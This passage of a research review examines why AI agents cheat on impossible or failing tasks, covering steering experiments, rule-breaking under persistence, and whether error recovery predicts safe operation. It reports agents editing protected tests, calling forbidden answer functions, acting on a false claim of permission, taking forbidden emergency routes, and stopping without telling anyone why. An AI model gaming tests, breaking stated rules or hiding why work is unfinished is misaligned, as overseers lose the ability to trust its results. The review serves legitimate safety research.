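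Detecting failure and being pushed by it are therefore partly linked in this model. At −0.25, the push weakened but the model still detected failure. The researchers also split the direction into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a remainder that had more to do with the task. At the same dose, suppressing the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%, while suppressing the remainder reduced it only to 70%. This suggests that developers might be able to weaken the push without hiding the failure. However, strong suppression of desperation also interfered with detecting failure, so removing the emotional part may do the same.

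Steering against desperation at −0.25 reduced cheating to 64%, a smaller reduction than steering against task badness produced, and steering along a random direction had no effect. These comparisons make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have reduced cheating as much. But the steering strengths that worked were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the experiment shows that the desperation direction can influence cheating but is much weaker evidence of how much it normally does.

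The evidence from the other two models is weaker. The researchers gave GPT-OSS solvable programming problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer. The task badness signal was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so it tracked failure rather than cheating. Suppressing it reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. But one of two random directions reduced cheating even more, to 1 run in 146, apparently because the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems honestly. Adding task badness didn't increase cheating.

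Gemma behaved more like Qwen on ImpossibleBench. Its cheating fell from 42% to 20% when the researchers suppressed the signal and rose to 56% when they added to it. But steering made no clear difference on a CheatBench task, where most cheating runs opened a competitor's file after at most one rejection. The researchers suggest that task badness matters only when the model recognises an act as forbidden, and the instructions for that task didn't clearly forbid opening the file. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

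### What makes an agent stop or go on

An agent that notices a dead end still has to choose what to do about it. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied this choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven ImpossibleBench tasks. The initial prompt stated that the tests contradicted each other and that editing them was out of scope, so the agents didn't have to work out that the task was impossible.

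Under these conditions the agents almost never broke the rule. In some runs, Zhang added a message saying that another agent had edited the tests and had either gone unpenalized or had the change blocked as a violation. No agent edited a protected test in 150 runs with either message or none. GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model that cheated in 86% of Ozer and Nti's runs, where the priorities were unclear. The studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that a clear limit can matter more than the failure.

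A false claim of permission was more effective than another agent's example at getting agents to edit the tests. In 52 further runs, a message claimed that a person had authorised the edit, although the original rule still applied, and agents edited the tests in three of these runs. Gemini did so once and undid the change on its next turn. Sol did so twice, both times when it had ordinary command-line and editing tools. With those tools, it seriously considered the edit in five of seven runs, compared with one of seven when it had to write out each change in a special format. Easier tools may therefore make an agent more likely to carry out a forbidden edit it is considering, but they also gave Sol more abilities in general, and the numbers are tiny.

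The wording of the instructions affected whether agents reported the problem when they stopped. With Zhang's prompt and the more restrictive tools, Fable reported it to a human in all six runs that had no message about other agents or permission. With the original ImpossibleBench wording, which tells agents to stop if the tests are flawed, it reported the problem in none of seven runs. It edited no tests in either case. Agents can apparently obey an instruction to stop so literally that nobody learns why the work is unfinished, so developers should also ask them to report the problem.

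Zhang also let teams of three agents share a message board, and the agents usually checked one another's claims before acting on them. Teams that mixed the three models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared to 14 of 21 for teams of three Sol agents. This fits the evidence from human crews that a different point of view helps with diagnosis, though a mixed team may do better simply because one of its members is better at the task.

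### Pressure or training?

Another explanation is that agents cheat because training rewarded them for passing tests, whether or not they had done the work. Failure would then be the situation in which they cheat, not the underlying reason. There is direct evidence that training can encourage cheating. OpenAI found in a review of one of its training runs that complex forms of cheating became more common as training went on, and that training then reinforced them. Phan and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding mild forms of gaming led models to tamper with the reward itself.

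The differences between models also favour this reading. Given identical tasks with the same contradictions, two models never cheated and another cheated every time. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three current ones on matched tasks, even after finding the opportunity to cheat. Weaker models presumably struggle more, so they should cheat more if struggling were the main cause. The small effects of threats and extra attempts also support this reading.

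Training alone doesn't explain why the same model cheats on one run and not another. Something has to change during the run, and task difficulty and the rise in task badness are both plausible explanations. But a model could have learned in training to try honest work first and take a shortcut if that fails. It would then cheat after failures without anything resembling pressure, and would use the task badness signal to decide when to switch. The steering results fit this account fairly well, since a model that registers less failure would have less reason to switch, but the larger effect of the emotional part is harder to explain this way.

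The two readings are compatible, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest how they might combine. If cheating ends a run of failures and also earns a reward, training on hard or impossible tasks could strengthen the link between failing and cheating. On present evidence, training probably has more to do with whether a model cheats, while repeated failure probably has more to do with when it cheats.

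Researchers could separate them more cleanly by training copies of one model on the same impossible tasks, rewarding one copy for passing by any means and another for stopping honestly, and then comparing how each responds as failures accumulate. OpenAI is already expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If pressure comes mostly from past rewards, that training should weaken the link between failure and cheating while leaving the model able to tell that it has failed.

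## Whether recovery predicts safe operation

A developer could measure safety directly by running an agent many times and counting the harmful acts, but rare harms make this expensive. If each run independently has a chance $p$ of causing harm, the chance that $n$ runs all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in 1,000, the developer needs enough harm-free runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

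$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

This takes about 3,000 runs of eight hours each, or 24,000 hours of agent time. If one harmful act occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700 runs, and testing has to start over when the model or harness changes. If a score from short tests predicted harm, it would save most of this work.

No published study has directly tested whether error recovery predicts safe operation. A direct test would require measuring recovery in a set of agents with short tests, then counting harmful acts by the same agents in later long runs. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it comes from studies of people.

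### Short tests and daily life

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with injuries involving the prefrontal part of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other frontal-lobe tests. Yet all three had severe difficulty carrying out several simple, open-ended tasks over 15 to 30 minutes, and they typically spent too long on one task.

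The three patients show that someone can pass the standard tests and still manage a longer stretch of work badly, though three cases are too few to show how common this is. A likely reason, given in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, is that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes.

This work led to the Multiple Errands Test, in which patients buy items, collect information and travel to set places without breaking a list of arbitrary rules. The examiner counts omissions and rule breaks, so the test can separate unfinished work from forbidden acts. According to *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, the test predicts behavioural difficulties in daily life better than standard tests do. Standard tests still have some use. In *The cooking task*, Doherty, Barker and colleagues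 (2015) gave 46 people without known brain injuries a simulated cooking task and found that rule detection, which card sorting also requires, contributed to how well participants planned and carried out a strategy.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out problems with memory or motivation, and argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't reactivate it after a delay without a cue in front of them. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a failure in agents that looks similar, though the cause may differ. When agents resumed a task, they sometimes stopped following safety constraints from earlier in the run. This happened in seven models, and the rate reached 11.5% in GPT-5.5. A recovery test that lasts only a few steps would not reveal this failure.

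The human research closest to the prediction claim concerns crime. In a study published in 2013, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues scanned the brains of 96 men before their release from prison. During the scan, the men had to respond quickly to one letter and hold back on another. The researchers measured activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a likely source of the error-related negativity, when the men responded wrongly. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of rearrest within four years of release were about twice as high for men with low activity as for men with high activity.

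Critics, including the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, objected that a link within one sample doesn't show how well a scan would forecast new cases. Doubled odds can also be of little practical use. Suppose police rearrest half of the low-activity men and a third of the high-activity men. If the groups are the same size, predicting rearrest for only the low-activity men will be right 58% of the time, and so will predicting that no man will be rearrested. Aharoni's team later reported modest to strong accuracy, but in the same 96 men.

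### Is recovery a separate ability?

Recovery can predict safety better than general ability does only if a model can be good at one and worse at the other. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) argues that this happens. Letta, which builds agents meant to learn from experience, gave a weak model, GPT-4o mini, a set of tasks in a Linux terminal and kept the runs that failed. It then had five stronger models start from the altered files and recorded commands from those runs.

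The five models averaged 26.3% on the original tasks and 11.2% when starting from the failed states, and their ranking changed. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on the original tasks, at 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 scored only 20.2% on the original tasks but came first in recovery.

The drop is hard to interpret because the recovery test includes only tasks that the weak model failed. If that model had solved 10% of the original tasks, and the other five could all solve those too, they would have averaged about 18% on the rest even with clean files. The change in ranking is more interesting, but five models are too few to show that recovery and ability are unrelated. Letta has a commercial interest in the problem, since its post recommends its own software for managing context.

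Another of Letta's comparisons avoids the selection problem. Models did worse when given only the altered files, worse still when also given a summary of the earlier commands, and worst when given the full list of commands. This agrees with the household-task experiments in which old failures in an agent's context made it less likely to succeed later.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, ran a larger test with better controls. They searched 4,568 ordinary runs for errors that agents had made on their own, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the exact state after 129 of these errors and had 12 models continue from there. They had looked for a fix to each error beforehand, and had found one for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and left 57 undecided.

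Each model continued with no help, with a notice that an earlier action was wrong, with the location of that action, or with a repair plan. The next table shows results for some models. In a complete recovery, the agent corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the task. In tasks with a live simulated user, it also had to follow policy and tell the user about the error.

| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, with plan | Complete recovery, with plan |
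|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% | 2% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol ran on only two of the three task sets, so its lead is approximate. Even for errors in those sets that had a known fix, it completed only 54% of recoveries with a plan.

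Telling the models about the error barely helped. In 1,437 runs per condition, they corrected 28 errors with no help, 33 when told either that there was an error or where it was, and 151 when given a plan. Deciding what to do about an error therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than noticing it, at least for these models.

Agents can complete a task without correcting an earlier error. On one set of tasks, agents completed 84 runs successfully but left the original error in place in 40 of them, including some where a duplicate payment remained. Model size was also a poor guide to recovery, since the 31-billion-parameter Gemma recovered more often than several larger open models.

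### Recovery and safety in the same models

Dokme and colleagues also report a measure with some bearing on safety. Some agents that never corrected the error kept changing the record it had affected, for example by buying data for the wrong phone line. On the telecom and banking tasks, gpt-oss-20b did this in 26% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25%. The three models that recovered best never did this.

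The association claim predicts this pattern. However, the researchers did not judge whether the extra changes were harmful, and the three best models may be more careful in general. The researchers' main recovery score can't be used to test the claim either, because it already requires agents to follow policy on some tasks.

In *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), the definition of recovery makes its association with safe operation almost inevitable. A run counts as a recovery only if the agent fetches missing evidence before taking a consequential action and also avoids the prohibited action. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted too early in 0.8% of cases and had the highest recovery rate, 86.7%. GLM-4.7-Flash acted too early in 74.7% of cases and fetched the evidence in only 1.7%.

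ImpasseBench, the test of coding agents at dead ends, scores recovery and safe operation separately. Chen and colleagues report how often each model solved tasks with no fault, how often it solved them after a temporary fault, and how often it made an unsafe request when it needed outside help.

| Model | Solved, no fault | Solved, temporary fault | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|
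| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 71.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 68.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 61.3% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 59.3% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 58.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 55.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 42.2% | 0% |

The first two columns rank the models in the same order, so we can't tell from these data whether recovery predicts anything that ability doesn't. The rank correlation between recovery and unsafe requests is +0.59, so models that recovered better tended to make more unsafe requests. With only eight models, this could easily be chance, and the correlation falls to +0.03 without the two Qwen models. Perseveration is no better a predictor, since the correlation between unsafe requests and the number of calls after sufficient evidence is +0.35. The temporary faults were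 mild, clearing after one or two retries, so the recovery column mostly measures ability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come closer to the right design. They scored 15 models on 12 measures, including robustness to faults and safety. To measure the first, they made tools fail at random and compared accuracy with and without the faults:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with faults}}{\text{accuracy without faults}},\ 1\right)$$

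An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% with faults scores 0.9, the second rate divided by the first. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of breaking a rule and the average severity of the violations. Safety is left out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

Most models scored near the maximum on robustness to faults, which leaves little variation that could predict safety. The faults also came from the tools, so the measure is weak evidence of how agents handle their own mistakes. The samples were small for measuring rare harms. In the basic test on customer-service tasks, each model attempted 26 tasks five times. Even 130 independent runs with no violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of 2.3%.

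In the same study, the most capable models from each provider followed the rules best, so general ability may predict safety. But *LiveClawBench* (2026) found no consistent relationship between capability and safety. The most capable model tested, Kimi-K2.7-Code, scored 51.3 on tasks that deducted points for privacy leaks, destructive changes and similar violations, while the less capable GLM-5.1 scored 59.5. Unsafe runs often happened because agents did more than the task required, such as gathering extra information.

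*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would break a rule to finish their work. An agent could complete each of the 97 office tasks only by breaking a rule, which in the main version appeared in an internal document. Nobody was available to give permission, so the right response was to do part of the work, stop and report.

Two of the models, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b, also appear in the *SecondChance* table. With a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B completed three times as many recoveries as gpt-oss-120b, but the two broke the document rules about equally often, in 66.0% and 64.9% of runs. This is only one pair of models, tested in different harnesses, but the comparison doesn't suggest that models that recover better also follow the rules more often.

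Lee and colleagues also tested persistence by telling agents to see the task through and sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Averaged over 12 models, violations of document rules rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. Almost all the violations in the persistent runs came after the agent had seen the rule. In a sample of runs that broke a rule only under persistence, the agent most often did so by using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked.

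An agent that finds another route when one is blocked has given up a failing strategy. A recovery test that rewards this without checking whether the new route is allowed could give its highest scores to agents that break the rules. However, persistence and recovery are different, and the violation rates would be lower in ordinary work because honest completion was impossible in these tasks.

### When better recovery adds harm

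The three-state model, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed, can show how recovery might raise or lower harm. Each time a run is contaminated, it eventually recovers with probability $r/(r+b)$ or else fails. On average, it therefore recovers $r/b$ times before it fails. If a share $u$ of recoveries uses a forbidden shortcut, the expected number of violations per run is

$$V = \frac{u\,r}{b}$$

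Suppose $u$ is 2%, $b$ is 0.05, and the error rate $q$ is 0.03. Raising $r$ from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the agent more reliable, reducing failures from one every 120 steps to one every 253, but it also increases rule violations from 0.04 to 0.12 per run.

Much of this rise comes from longer runs. Violations per 1,000 steps rise only from 0.33 to 0.47. This rate can't exceed $uq$, or 0.6, however good recovery becomes, because an agent can't recover more often than it makes errors.

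Real tasks also end, so it's more useful to look at runs that stop after 100 steps if they haven't failed by then. The table gives averages per run for the same values of $q$, $b$ and $u$.

| | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 89% | 56% | 32% |
| Steps spent contaminated | 17.8 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| New errors | 0.95 | 1.77 | 2.31 |
| Forbidden shortcuts | 0 | 0.023 | 0.039 |

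Better recovery reduces harms that build up while an error goes uncorrected, as when an agent keeps sending customers the wrong price. It also reduces harms that come with failure, such as a database left half-moved. It does not prevent harm that occurs at the moment of an error, and because runs last longer, they include more errors. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs state by state and, for nine errors, could identify exactly when repair became impossible. In all nine cases, this happened when the agent took the wrong action.

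Whether better recovery makes an agent safer overall depends on how dangerous it is to leave an error in place. Suppose each contaminated step has a chance $m$ of causing harm as bad as a forbidden shortcut. Counting only these two kinds of harm, the expected harm in a 100-step run is $11.3m + 0.023$ at $r = 0.1$ and $6.4m + 0.039$ at $r = 0.3$. The two are equal when $m$ is about one in 300, so better recovery makes the agent safer only when $m$ is higher than that. If a shortcut is ten times as bad as the other harm, the break-even point rises to about one in 30.

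These values are invented, and the real share of harmful recoveries probably varies widely. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a fault in which a server carries out a request but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that retries may then charge a customer twice. Agents using two small open models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault, but in only 39.0% of the matching runs with it.

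Simply retrying the request duplicated its effect in 53% of all trials, including all 400 trials on five kinds of work with no protection against duplicates. On three kinds where the server could recognise a repeated request, no duplicates occurred once the agent labelled its requests. Retrying can therefore be harmless or almost certain to do damage, depending on the system around the agent.

The effect also depends on how developers improve recovery. If training raises $r$ from 0.1 to 0.3 and reduces the share of forbidden shortcuts from 2% to below about 1.2%, a 100-step run will contain fewer violations. Training that rewards an agent for finishing the task after an error, however it does so, could easily increase that share.

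### A study that would test the claim

To test whether recovery predicts safe operation, researchers would first score each agent on short tests. They could restore the state after an agent's own error, as *SecondChance* does, and record whether the agent corrects the error. They should score rule-following separately, so that safety isn't part of the recovery score.

The short tests should also include dead ends, where the agent ought to stop, and temporary faults, where it ought to try again. Dead ends would measure over-persistence, and temporary faults would measure premature handoff. Scoring only how quickly an agent stops would reward one that gives up at every difficulty.

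Researchers also need to measure each agent's ability on separate tasks with no planted faults. In an analysis of 156 models, Haznitrama and colleagues found one general factor behind scores on ten benchmarks, and their card-sorting benchmark also correlates with general ability. Any recovery score is likely to correlate with ability too. To separate recovery from ability, researchers could train copies of the same model to recover well or badly while keeping their ability similar. They should also run every model in several harnesses, since recovery depends on both the model and the harness.

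The long runs would come later, on new tasks of several hundred steps. The simulated workplace should contain rules in documents, irreversible actions, and an interruption after which the agent has to resume its work. Short runs would miss some of the harm. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), none of 16 unsafe runs went wrong in the first four turns, and only half had by turn 11.

To count harmful acts, researchers should compare the state of the workplace before and after each action. Searching the logs for suspicious commands isn't enough, since such a search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found. People who judge unclear cases should not know the agents' recovery scores.

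For model $i$ in harness $j$ on task $k$, let $H_{ijk}$ be 1 if the run contains a harmful act. A suitable analysis would be

$$\ln\frac{P(H_{ijk}=1)}{P(H_{ijk}=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_R R_{ij} + \beta_C C_{ij} + m_i + h_j + t_k$$

where $R$ is recovery, $C$ is ability, and the last three terms allow for other differences between models, harnesses and tasks. The claim requires $\beta_R$ to be negative. It also requires recovery scores to improve forecasts for models that the researchers left out when they fitted the equation, compared with forecasts from ability alone. If the sign of $\beta_R$ changes from one harness to another, recovery isn't a dependable warning sign even if it works on average.

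A study of whether recovery predicts safe operation would require harm to be fairly common. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 5% and 2.5% would require about 900 independent runs in each group. For a difference between 0.2% and 0.1%, it would require about 23,500. Researchers would so have to build tasks with more opportunities for harm than ordinary work has. The harm rates on those tasks would not carry over to real use, though the ranking of agents might. Runs of the same model also resemble each other, so adding models would help more than adding runs.

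The intervention claim also needs a randomised experiment. Researchers could give the same agents either a recovery aid (such as the ability to rewind their files), a tool for asking a human for help, both or neither. They would count harmful acts, completed tasks and both types of stopping error in each of the four groups. In ImpasseBench, the tool for asking a human greatly reduced unsafe requests, so a recovery aid might be safe only when an agent also has an accepted way to stop. If the aid increased harm in agents that couldn't ask for help but not in those that could, developers should add the help tool before the recovery aid.
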